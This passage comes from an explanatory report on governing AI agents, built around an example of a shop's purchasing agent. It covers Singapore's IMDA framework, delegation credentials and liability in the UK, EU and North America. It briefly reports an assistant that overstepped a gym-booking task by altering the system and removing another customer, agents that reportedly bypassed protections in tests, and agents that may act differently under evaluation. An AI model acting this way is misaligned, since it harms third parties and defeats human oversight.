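Customers who deal with a company's agent should know that it is an agent, what it can decide and whom to contact if something goes wrong. Employees who work with agents need training in how the agents fail. IMDA adds that employees must keep practising the underlying work. If agents take over the tasks on which junior staff learn, the company may eventually have nobody who can do the work when an agent breaks down, and fewer people who can judge an agent's work.

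### A purchasing agent with spending limits

IMDA sets no amounts for spending limits or approvals, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the shop owner from the mug order lets the agent handle all restocking. The shop places about 200 orders a month, 170 of them for less than $100. The owner sets these limits:

| Order | What the agent may do | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100, from a known supplier | Place the order, up to $600 a day in total | Reviews a sample each week |
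| Over $100 and up to $2,500, or smaller but from a new supplier | Prepare the order | Approves the final terms |
| Over $2,500 | Collect quotes | Places the order personally |

If the small orders all go to known suppliers, the owner receives about one approval request a day, compared with nearly seven if every order needed approval. The owner is interrupted less often but accepts that some small mistakes will get through. For example, an agent that kept reordering the same $90 box of napkins would buy six before the daily limit stopped it.

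The payment service should enforce the limits, so that they hold even if the agent misreads its instructions. However, some suppliers invoice after delivery, so the agent could commit the shop to a purchase without making a payment. The owner would have to tell those suppliers not to accept larger orders without confirmation.

The mug order falls in the middle row. If the owner approves a request for 500 mugs at $2,000 and the sourcing agent then buys 5,000, the approval came too early to prevent the mistake. The sourcing agent should therefore only be able to bring back an offer for the owner to approve. The shop's software would automatically reject an offer of $20,000 because it exceeds $2,500, but an offer of 600 mugs for $2,400 would pass that check. IMDA recommends that agents exchange structured data instead of free text. A separate field for the $2,000 maximum would let the software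 catch this smaller error too, so that the owner doesn't have to notice it.

Testing would help, but it could not replace the limits. If the developer ran 500 realistic trial orders and the agent got every one right, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. For a shop with 200 orders a month, that would be slightly more than one wrong order a month.

If 5,000 mugs arrive anyway, the framework has no rule for dividing the extra $18,000. The shop would have to rely on its contracts or on general law to recover anything from the companies behind the agents. The framework is also of limited help with the commission. IMDA lists biased vendor selection as a possible harm and advises organisations to ask suppliers about their agents' capabilities and data handling, but the owner would have to think of asking about commissions too.

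### Six cyber agencies advise more caution

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), focuses on security. Many of its recommendations match IMDA's: minimum access, a separate identity for each agent, gradual deployment, detailed logs, and human approval for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions.

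The six agencies are stricter than IMDA about which tasks suit an agent. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and should prioritise containing risk over efficiency. IMDA lets organisations accept the risk that remains after they take precautions, if they consider it tolerable. Terminal 3's payroll agent would probably fail the agencies' test, since IMDA itself describes the payroll process as high-stakes.

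In one of the agencies' examples, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, and changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action appears under the agent's identity. Spending limits would reduce the shop's loss from such an attack, but the attack might not be apparent from the logs. The agencies also warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations, which makes good test results less reassuring.

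The agencies insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. They accept approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions and add a human approver for high-stakes ones.

IMDA and the agencies also divide responsibility differently. IMDA makes the deploying organisation accountable and tells it to manage its suppliers. The agencies address developers, vendors and operators directly, with advice on secure design mainly for developers and advice on deployment and monitoring for vendors and operators. But they leave organisations to define legal accountability in their own policies, so they don't settle who pays for a mistake either.

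Even the rule about low-risk tasks can be difficult to apply. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) described an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. Booking a gym class sounds low-risk, and the user would have had little reason to expect the agent could alter other people's bookings. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by advising individuals to review and approve what their agents do.

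### What companies report

The best available evidence on how companies use the framework comes from the case studies that IMDA published with it. These show that companies can follow many of its recommendations, but not that the framework caused them to or that it prevents harm. For example, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, began introducing coding agents in October 2025, three months before the framework's launch. IMDA also asks for examples of responsible deployment, so companies with embarrassing failures have little reason to contribute.

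Most of the figures concern savings. Dayos reports that replacing its old ticketing system cut annual licence costs by $121,000. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, reports that its agent reduced the time a financial institution needed for security questionnaires from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Neither figure measures how often the agents make mistakes or how many of those mistakes human reviewers catch.

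Some organisations in the cases also depart from the advice or relax it. Stability Solutions, which builds blockchain software, gives its 26 internal agents access to as much information as possible, which is hard to reconcile with IMDA's recommendation to give agents minimum access. But its employees check outsiders' messages before they reach an agent that talks to the public, though the company expects to drop this check as the agent improves. GovTech found that approval requests burdened its programmers, so it let them choose isolated environments in which agents can run some commands without asking. This is reasonable if the isolation works, because it limits how far a mistake can spread.

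### Voluntary guidance and binding law

Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' behaviour. That accountability comes from other laws, since the framework itself creates no liability. MDDI (2025) told parliament that broad legislation, such as the Personal Data Protection Act and the Workplace Fairness Act, already covers many AI risks. The framework could still affect liability indirectly, because courts sometimes consult published guidance when they decide what reasonable care required. A company that ignored IMDA's advice might therefore find it harder to defend against a negligence claim.

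In May 2026, the member of parliament Sylvia Lim asked what would lead the government to turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors (MDDI, 2026). MDDI has since said that it considers how organisations deploy the technology, what harms may arise and how well existing measures work. Those factors give the government room to respond to new problems, but a company could not use them to predict when rules will become binding.

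Regulation has moved faster in finance. In October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, issued guidelines that make financial institutions accountable for the AI in their services even when another company develops or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The guidelines follow IMDA's approach of holding the deployer accountable, but they come from the regulator that supervises those institutions.

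The same month, IMDA also introduced a guide to testing agents and an accreditation scheme for companies that test AI, as AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reported. Accredited testers could give customers better evidence than a company's own account of its safeguards. In November, MP Tin Pei Ling raised a motion on national digital identity infrastructure. According to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026), Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, replied that Singapore was working with industry, regulators and international partners on safeguards and standards for agents.

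## Authority passed from a person to an agent and on to other agents

The owner's $2,000 limit in the mug order is useless unless it reaches the sourcing agent. Digital identity engineers are designing credentials to carry such limits from one agent to the next. A credential is a digitally signed file that shows who gave an agent permission and on what terms. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, by Bucci and Lu, sets out what a system of such credentials would have to do. It is an early draft written for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops open standards for proving identity online. The foundation's Trusted AI Agents working group linked to the draft in an agenda for 11 May (*Meeting Notes*, 2026).

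### Capability and authority

Like agency lawyers, Bucci and Lu distinguish an agent's authority from its capability, meaning what it can technically do. An agent that holds the shop's card details may be able to spend $25,000, but if the owner set a limit of $2,000, it has authority to spend only that much. A human buyer with the same card would probably respect the limit, because professional norms and the risk of dismissal discourage overspending. Bucci and Lu warn that if nothing checks a software agent's spending against the limit, the distinction disappears in practice and only the agent's capability limits what it spends.

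Checking that an agent stayed within its limits doesn't help if the limits leave out something important. A café owner who needs mugs may assume that any buyer would choose ones that survive a dishwasher. A human buyer would know this or ask, but an agent may buy whatever fits the written terms. Bucci and Lu therefore think people must specify limits more carefully for software than for each other.

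It is also hard to predict which permissions an agent will need, because the model chooses its steps as it works. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a companion draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that pays bills the day before they are due. The agent needs permission to move money, but that permission would also let it make a risky investment. A narrower permission could cover only payments to companies that already bill the user, but the agent would then have to ask about each new company.

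### How a delegation credential works

The simplest way to let an agent act for you is to give it your password. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation and compare it to telling a friend your personal entry code for a nightclub. You can't cancel the friend's access without changing your own code, and the club can't tell which of you came in. In delegation, the friend would have a separate code that you could cancel and the club could recognise. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale* argues that OAuth, the standard behind "Sign in with Google", mostly works as impersonation in practice.

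South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose adding delegation to OAuth and to OpenID Connect, a related standard for confirming who a user is. Their design uses three signed files, called tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
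- The delegation token, which the user signs, links the other two and lists what the agent may do. It also gives an expiry time or an address where services can check for cancellation, and it can include an address for logs.

The signatures let a shop or payment service confirm who issued each token and that nobody has altered it since. The shop or service checks all three tokens before it acts on the agent's request.

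Users can state the terms in plain language instead of code. In South and colleagues' example, a user tells the agent that it may read and change folders about one project but not the financial ones. A language model turns this into a list of permitted and blocked folders, which the user corrects and approves. Ordinary software then enforces the list, so the limit holds even if someone tricks the agent. The translation is the weak point, because the model may misread the instruction and the user may miss the error in a long list.

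When an agent passes on part of its task, it should pass on only the permissions that part requires. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests doing this with tokens based on macaroons, a 2014 design. For example, a payment service would attach a code to the token, calculated from the token's terms and a secret key. To add a restriction, an agent calculates a new code from the old code and the restriction, and replaces the old code with the new one before passing on the token. The next agent can't recover the old code, so it can't remove the restriction. The payment service can detect any change by repeating the calculation with its key.

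Bucci and Lu report that few systems use macaroons so far. They consider OAuth Token Exchange more mature and better at recording who delegated to whom. However, *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for a new internet standard, objects that Token Exchange treats this record as "informational only" and does not force permissions to narrow. Developers therefore have to choose between the maturity and better records of Token Exchange and the firmer limits of macaroons, or combine the two.

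Bucci and colleagues advise against a complete ban on agents passing on their permissions, because a blocked agent may share its password or relay another agent's requests as its own, and the record would then show the wrong actor. They would instead let people state a preference against delegation. Under agency law, by contrast, an agent ordinarily needs the principal's consent to appoint a subagent. A credential that allows further delegation for technical reasons could therefore be mistaken for the owner's consent, unless its terms deal with consent separately.

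The owner can cancel the first agent's permission, which should also cancel every permission that depends on it. An action may be under way at the moment of cancellation, and Bucci and Lu want rules on whether it may finish. Expiry times limit the damage from permissions that nobody remembers to cancel. Bucci and Lu also want services to check permissions at each action, because a permission that was valid at login may have ended since. Like IMDA, they would normally block an action if the check can't be completed.

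The record has to show the whole chain of delegation. In Bucci and colleagues' example, Alice gives Bob access to something she owns, Bob gives Carol part of that access, and Carol gives part of hers to Dave. If Dave misuses it, Alice may never have heard of him, but her record leads to Bob, Bob's leads to Carol, and Carol's leads to Dave. The record must also tie each permission to the action it allowed. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, describes a system that signed the two separately, which let an attacker attach a different request to a valid permission. A single signature covering both fixed the problem.

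### The mug order with credentials

Suppose the owner and the shop's agent issue these credentials, and the payment service checks both:

| Term | From the owner to the shop's agent | From the shop's agent to the sourcing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Read stock records, request quotes, buy mugs | Request quotes, buy mugs |
| Quantity | 500 at most | 500 at most |
| Budget | $2,000 in total | $2,000 in total |
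| Expiry | Friday, 6 p.m. | Wednesday, 6 p.m. |

When the sourcing agent tries to pay $20,000, the payment service blocks the purchase. If the order lists quantities in a form that software can read, the service would also block an order for 5,000 mugs at 40 cents each, even though that would fit the budget. If the shop's agent had mistakenly written 5,000 in the second credential, the owner's limit of 500 would still apply, and the signed credentials would show which agent made the mistake.

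The budget has to cover all purchases together. Otherwise the sourcing agent could place ten orders of 500 mugs for $2,000 each, leaving the shop with the same 5,000 mugs and $20,000 bill. The shop's agent could also give two sourcing agents $2,000 each. Neither credential would exceed the owner's, but the two agents could spend $4,000 between them. Narrowing each permission doesn't prevent this, because spending uses up a shared budget, whereas reading a file doesn't use up the permission to read it. The payment service therefore needs to keep a running total of all spending under the owner's original grant.

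Some bad purchases would pass every check. The sourcing agent could buy 500 mugs at $4 from the seller that pays the commission while another seller charges $3.50. The mugs could also arrive cracked, and Tomašev and colleagues note that AP2, a standard for signed permissions to spend money, has no built-in way to hold the payment until someone checks the goods or to reverse it afterwards. If the owner found mugs at a trade fair on Tuesday and forgot to cancel the order, the agent could still buy 500 more on Wednesday. In their threat model, Bucci and colleagues use the term "ghost execution" for cases like this, where the permission is still valid but the reason for it has gone.

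The chain also fails if the first limit is wrong. If the language model misread the owner's instruction as a $20,000 budget and the owner approved it without noticing the error, every later check would enforce the wrong number. And the payment service cannot stop an order that the seller invoices after delivery.

### What a valid credential leaves open

Even a perfect chain of credentials doesn't settle the legal position. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether the person who granted the permission had the right to do so. They call this the legal attribution gap.

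Suppose a shop owner dismissed an employee last week, but the employee's login still works and the employee uses it to sign the first credential. All the signatures are genuine, and the agent buys 500 mugs for $2,000. The credential proves that the employee's account approved the purchase. Whether the shop must pay depends on facts outside the credential, such as whether the seller had good reason to believe the employee still worked there.

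A purchase that breaks the credential's terms may still bind the shop. A seller who never saw the $2,000 limit might argue that the agent had apparent authority, if a court were willing to apply that rule to software. South and colleagues expect sellers to need this argument less, because credentials would let them check an agent's permission directly. A seller who could easily have checked the limit and chose not to would also find it harder to argue that it was reasonable to believe the agent had authority.

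South and colleagues find further support in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and one skips it, the other may be able to avoid the effects of an error the procedure would have caught. If the seller had agreed to check credentials and did not, the owner might avoid paying for 4,500 unwanted mugs. However, the rule covers errors in messages between the parties to a deal, so it might not help if the mistake arose earlier, between the two agents on the buyer's side.

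Blycha and colleagues propose to close the gap with a register that ties each agent to an identified person or company, and with legal terms that software checks before each action. An injured person would then have someone to bring a claim against, but the proposal would not establish which of several registered companies was at fault. They also list participants outside the framework as one of its limits.

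### Liability along a chain of agents

Tomašev and colleagues base liability on contracts. If agent A gives a task to agent B, and B gives part of it to agent C, A has no contract with C. B must check C's work and answer to A for all of it, and can then claim against C. Since software can't pay damages, A, B and C must stand for the people and companies behind the agents. The arrangement resembles agency law's rule on subagents.

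In the mug order, the owner would claim the extra $18,000 from the developer of the shop's agent. If the company behind the sourcing agent was at fault, the developer would then claim against that company. The owner would not have to find out which agent made the mistake. But this works only if the developer's terms of service accept responsibility for other companies' agents, and a developer that writes its own terms has good reason to exclude that responsibility.

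For longer chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. An enforced budget makes the first option more realistic, because a developer that knows the sourcing agent can't spend more than $2,000 can estimate its losses and insure against them. Asking is still cheaper for the developer, so many would probably do that, and the owner would be back to approving requests. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against putting people into a chain merely to take the blame for outcomes they can't control.

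People outside the chain usually have no contract to rely on. Suppose a building manager's agent hands control of the heating to an energy company's agent, which relies on a start-up's forecasting agent. The heating goes off during a frost, a pipe bursts, and the flat below suffers $30,000 of damage. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) examines how American law might treat such cases. The building manager could be liable for carelessly choosing an unsuitable agent. Once that agent starts choosing others, Gabison and Xian think a claim for careless supervision is more likely. The companies that provide the agents could be liable without proof of carelessness if a court treats the software as a product, but usually only for carelessness if it treats the software as a service.

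A court could make each company pay according to its contribution, but Gabison and Xian say courts dislike this because the shares are hard to estimate. When courts can't separate the causes, they tend to use joint and several liability, which lets the injured person claim the full amount from any one defendant. The neighbour could collect all $30,000 from the energy company, which would then have to recover what it could from the others. This protects the neighbour if the start-up is bankrupt, but the energy company may pay for a mistake it didn't make. Gabison and Xian therefore advise companies to agree on their shares by contract beforehand.

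A simpler rule would hold only the company behind the coordinating agent liable. Gabison and Xian object that the companies behind the other agents would then have no incentive to improve them. That objection is weaker if the coordinating company can recover its losses by contract or choose better suppliers, but a small company may be able to do neither.

Much of this analysis is untested, and Gabison and Xian rely partly on hypothetical cases. They also assume that a person can be vicariously liable for an AI agent's wrongs, although the law doesn't currently treat software as capable of committing one. Their arguments about careless selection and supervision are stronger, because they concern what people and companies did themselves. Credentials and logs would help prove such claims by showing what limits each company set, but separate evidence would be needed to show whether a company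 had tested its agent properly.

### Administrative law as an alternative model

Credentials also do not establish whether someone should have delegated a decision at all. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu proposes five conditions for legitimate delegation: authorisation, limited scope, oversight that users can understand, the ability to contest what the agent does, and the preservation of people's own skills. Credentials mainly help with the first two.

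Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, considers using AI to govern AI, for example to decide which risks should trigger a full safety evaluation. The paper draws on American administrative law, which governs how Congress delegates power to public agencies. Congress faces a similar problem when it delegates a technical subject to an agency that knows more about it but may depart from what Congress intended.

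Caputo describes rules that require Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates power, and to grant that power explicitly on questions of major importance. Caputo suggests that some decisions about AI, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous systems, might have to stay with humans or under close human direction. For other thresholds, an AI system could do the research and propose a figure, which an accountable person would accept or reject.

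Procedural rules also require an agency to give its real reasons, consider the evidence and, when it makes rules, let the people affected comment on its plans. Judges can check whether it did these things even when they can't tell whether its technical conclusion was right. In hard look review, judges examine how the agency reached its decision.

Caputo doesn't discuss shopping, but these rules would add safeguards to the mug order. The owner could treat any unusually large order as a major question that needs explicit permission, even if it fits the budget. The owner could also require the agent to record, before paying, which sellers it compared and why it chose one. A reviewer who knows nothing about mugs could then see whether the agent had asked only one seller or passed over a cheaper offer. That would help expose the commission's influence, which a spending limit can't do.

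The comparison is weaker for enforcement. A court can send a decision back to an agency to reconsider, but sending back a purchase doesn't recover the money. Review would have to happen before payment, when it causes the most delay. The demand for real reasons is also hard to apply, since a model's written reasons can't be fully trusted. Caputo hopes research into the inner workings of AI models will eventually provide better evidence of their reasons than anyone can get from human officials.

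The legal model is unsettled. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of the laws they administer, and Caputo describes administrative law as often vague and in serious upheaval. Its procedures are also slow, since collecting and answering public comments can take months. They are less suited to a single order for mugs than to decisions that will apply many times, such as a company's standing rules for what its agents may buy and from whom.

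## UK regulators: existing law binds whoever deploys the agent

A company can ignore Singapore's framework without breaking any law. British regulators have concentrated on laws that companies already have to obey. On 30 October 2026, four of them published a joint statement on personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. The four cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF):

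- The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law.
- The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial firms.
- The Information Commission (ICO) enforces data protection law.
- Ofcom regulates communications, including online safety.

The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes how existing law applies to personal agents, what each regulator is already doing, and how the regulators will work together. The DRCF had stated the main rule in March, in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). An agent may act with some autonomy, but this "does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance." The March paper explores possible developments and is not official policy, but on this point it describes law already in force.

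One agent can come under several of these laws at once. The law firm Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that uses someone's personal data to commit fraud on a streaming platform, which could involve all four regulators. The ICO expects traceable logs and meaningful human involvement. Under its Consumer Duty rule, the FCA expects financial firms to show that they are trying to achieve good outcomes for customers. Ashurst warns that the regulators' expectations may conflict, which is one reason for them to issue joint statements.

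The March paper also sorts agents into five levels of autonomy. The regulators thought most agents then in use needed close supervision and could handle only a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim. They described truly autonomous agents as a future possibility. The deployer is responsible at every level, so a company cannot reduce its responsibility by supervising its agent less. That avoids the problem Oliver saw in agency law, where operators could escape liability by failing to control their programs.

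### Companies that use agents to serve customers

The most detailed British guidance is the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (9 March 2026). It is for businesses whose agents answer questions, process refunds or recommend products. The CMA tells them they are as responsible for an agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent.

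Consumer law places duties directly on the business that deals with the customer, so this comparison does not require a court to treat software as an employee. If a shop's AI agent misstates the right to a refund, the shop itself has misled the customer.

The CMA advises businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions. It also advises businesses to train and test the agent with consumer law in mind, monitor it, and fix problems quickly. For example, if an agent sometimes overlooks the extended returns period that a shop has promised, the shop should correct the agent's instructions promptly, especially if it serves many people or vulnerable customers.

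How closely a person must watch the agent is less clear. The CMA asks for a human who actively checks that the agent makes correct decisions, but in its examples it asks only that someone with suitable experience regularly review the agent's exchanges. A shop whose agent answers 5,000 questions a day could manage regular reviews but probably not active checking.

The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and order it to compensate customers. Since April 2025, it has been able to impose these fines without first going to court. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, reports fines of more than £11.8 million and redress of more than £2.3 million between April and October 2026. These figures show that the CMA uses its powers, but they cover consumer enforcement in general and don't show how it would treat a mistake by an agent.

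The law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that the guidance is not legally binding. A business could depart from the CMA's advice on testing and still comply with the law if its agent treated customers properly, but following the advice would not guarantee compliance, because the agent could still mislead them.

### Companies that supply agents to consumers

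A personal agent works for the consumer, so the company behind it has different duties from a shop that uses a customer service agent. The CMA explained these duties when Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November 2026.

Suppliers know far more about their agents than customers do, and the CMA (2026) expects them to act on the risks. They must explain the agent's limitations when people sign up. During use, they must explain what could happen if the agent gets more access or more freedom to act, and make those settings easy to change. Their terms must match their advertising and must not surprise customers about who is responsible when something goes wrong. A supplier that advertises an agent as able to handle all of a customer's shopping would therefore struggle to rely on an obscure clause making the user responsible for every mistake.

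The CMA had discussed the launch with Meta for several weeks, and Meta changed its terms to make them fairer. The CMA has not listed the changes, so it is hard to judge how much consumers gained. The CMA is still reviewing how Muse works in practice.

Other companies have been less forthcoming. On 16 November, the regulators sent ministers a joint letter setting out, according to the DRCF (2026), what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators." Loosemore also criticises the government for having no published position on agents that use public services for citizens. Consumer law was not written for an agent that fills in a benefits claim, and a mistake in the claim could leave someone without money for rent.

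The FCA followed on 24 November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits and has given firms examples of good and poor practice.

### The data protection enquiries

On 8 October, the ICO announced that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The enquiries concern tests in which agents reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

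The ICO has found nobody in breach. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) stresses that the enquiries are still open and that the ICO has imposed no penalties. Ten of the largest model developers have changed their data protection practices or promised to, and the ICO is checking whether they follow through. It also opened a six-week call for evidence on agents, which it will use to write guidance and a statutory code.

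### The mug order under British law

The CMA's rules would give little protection to the shop owner in the mug order. British consumer law protects individuals who buy mainly for purposes outside their trade, and the owner bought the mugs for a business. The owner would have to rely on contracts and general law instead. If English law governed the agent developer's standard terms, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 could allow a court to refuse to enforce some unreasonable exclusions of liability, but the owner would have to bring the claim.

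Suppose instead that the owner wanted 500 mugs as gifts for guests at a family wedding. The owner would then be a consumer, who can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The owner could return all 5,000 mugs and recover the $20,000, but might have to pay to send several pallets back. Nobody would need to work out which agent made the mistake. The right to cancel does not cover goods made to the customer's specifications, so the owner could not use it if the mugs had the couple's names on them.

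Consumer law would also help with the commission. In one of the CMA's examples, a service whose agent finds customers the cheapest matching deals should tell them how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results, and what links it has with suppliers. The developer of a personal shopping agent would find it hard to justify hiding a commission paid by the seller the agent recommends.

The distinction between consumers and businesses makes sense for a large company with lawyers. But a sole trader has much less protection than a consumer who uses the same agent on the same standard terms, and often understands the software no better.

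### The same rule in Canada and the United States

A Canadian case tested a company's responsibility for its chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and later applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused it.

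In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Moffatt had no reason to think one part was less accurate than another. The tribunal awarded C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

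The tribunal's decision is narrower than the claim in *Who Owns the Agent?* that the case confirms a company is responsible for anything that acts on its website. The chatbot only gave information, and a customer's reliance on a company's own statement is a familiar kind of claim. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts. The case does not settle what happens when one company's agent misleads another company's agent and no person reads the exchange.

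California has written part of the rule into statute. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff."

The statute removes one defence without creating new liability. An injured person must still prove the other parts of a claim, such as carelessness. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else. In the mug order, the developer of the shop's agent could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose the quantity on its own, but the developer could argue that the owner gave the agent too much freedom to spend or that the sourcing agent changed the number.

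The arguments that AB 316 bars may be hard to separate from those it allows. A developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen the order because the model behaves unpredictably. This argument is about foreseeability but relies on the same facts as the barred defence. Courts will have to decide how much of it to accept.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, similarly holds companies responsible for what their agents do, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. Zweifel-Keegan adds that criminal hacking laws may not apply as broadly. Crimes often require intent, which is harder to establish when a program determined the steps.

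### Consumer rules that assume a human reader

The main objection to relying on existing law is that its drafters had human decisions in mind. Much of consumer law requires sellers to give people information before they buy. Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, argues that the EU's disclosure rules assume a human reader. When an agent does the shopping, a seller could display everything the law requires without the consumer seeing any of it.

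The EU's rule on order buttons shows the difficulty. Immediately before an online order, the seller must clearly show the main features of the goods and the total price. The consumer must then explicitly acknowledge that the order obliges them to pay, usually by pressing a button that says so. If the seller gets this wrong, the contract does not bind the consumer. Britain kept a similar rule after leaving the EU.

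When an agent presses the button, it is unclear whether the consumer has acknowledged anything. If the agent's click does not count, consumers could refuse to pay for what their agents buy, and many sellers would probably block agents. If it does count, a warning meant to make a person pause reaches only software. Legislators could require agents to pass the warning on, but then the user would have to approve each purchase.

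Rules against misleading sales practices raise a related problem, because whether a practice breaks them generally depends on how it would affect an average consumer. Suppose a seller's website says its mugs are the cheapest available, in text that software can read but people can't see. That text might mislead a shopping agent without misleading any human shopper.

Busch's point applies less to protections that don't depend on reading. The right to return the wedding mugs works equally well whether a person or an agent ordered them, and so do rules on faulty goods. An agent may make some disclosures more useful, since it can read 40 pages of terms that most people would skip, but this helps the consumer only if the agent reports what matters.

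### How far the EU AI Act covers agents

The EU also has a law written specifically for AI, the AI Act, but it has no separate category for agents. The Act defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission interpreted this as requiring some independence from human involvement. AI agents easily meet that test, so the Act covers them.

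A deployer's duties depend mostly on what the agent is for. An agent that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness is generally high-risk. Its provider must design it so that people can oversee it, and its deployer must assign someone competent to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. A company that uses a general-purpose agent to screen applicants can also take on the provider's duties, because it has changed the agent's intended purpose.

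An agent that buys mugs is not on the high-risk list, so the log requirement would not apply to the mug order. The Act's remaining rules would mostly ban certain harmful forms of manipulation and require the provider to make sure people know when they are dealing with AI. Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can consider autonomy and access to tools, among other factors, when it decides which models these duties cover.

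The Act therefore does more to prevent a biased hiring decision than an expensive shopping mistake. It also sets no rule on who must compensate the buyer. According to AIhub, the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has pushed meaningful enforcement of the high-risk rules back to 2027 and 2028.

### The regulators' reply

British regulators answer the objection by saying that the law mostly sets general standards, such as fairness, that do not depend on a particular technology. CXM's *UK Regulator Reminds Businesses* quotes the CMA's view that what matters most is the "effects on consumer decision-making, not the novelty of the technology". Under that approach, hidden text that tricks a shopping agent could be unlawful because the consumer ends up with a worse deal. A court would still have to accept that the agent's choice was legally the consumer's decision.

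The CMA's statement on Muse also partly answers Busch. If people no longer read the seller's information before each purchase, they can at least read the supplier's information when they decide what the agent may do. A clear warning at that point may be more useful than 50 order buttons that nobody sees, but it can't include the price or features of a product the agent hasn't found yet.

The regulators acknowledge that existing rules do not resolve everything. In April, the DRCF said that agents were outpacing oversight and blurring liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). Neely reports that the ICO admitted in October that it sees technical obstacles to making current methods of training AI models comply with data protection law, and that it has raised these limits of the law with the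 government. Neely describes such cases as "at the edge". The ICO's admission concerns training, so it does not show that the law fails to cover what agents do afterwards.

UK Finance (2025), which represents banks and payment companies, told the regulators that it was unclear how existing principles apply to agents, particularly on liability. Its members have an interest in limiting what they might have to pay, but their concern is reasonable, because a bank that knows it must treat its customers fairly still does not know how much it can recover from the developer whose model caused a mistake. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, likewise finds that the largest gaps in liability concern model developers.

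The think tank interface argues that developers of highly autonomous agents should take on more responsibility, because users have little control over them. It points to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. This proposal would matter more to a small shop that uses another company's agent to answer customers than it would for a personal agent such as Muse, which Meta both develops and supplies to consumers. Under the CMA's rule, the shop is responsible for the agent even if it had no practical way to find a fault.

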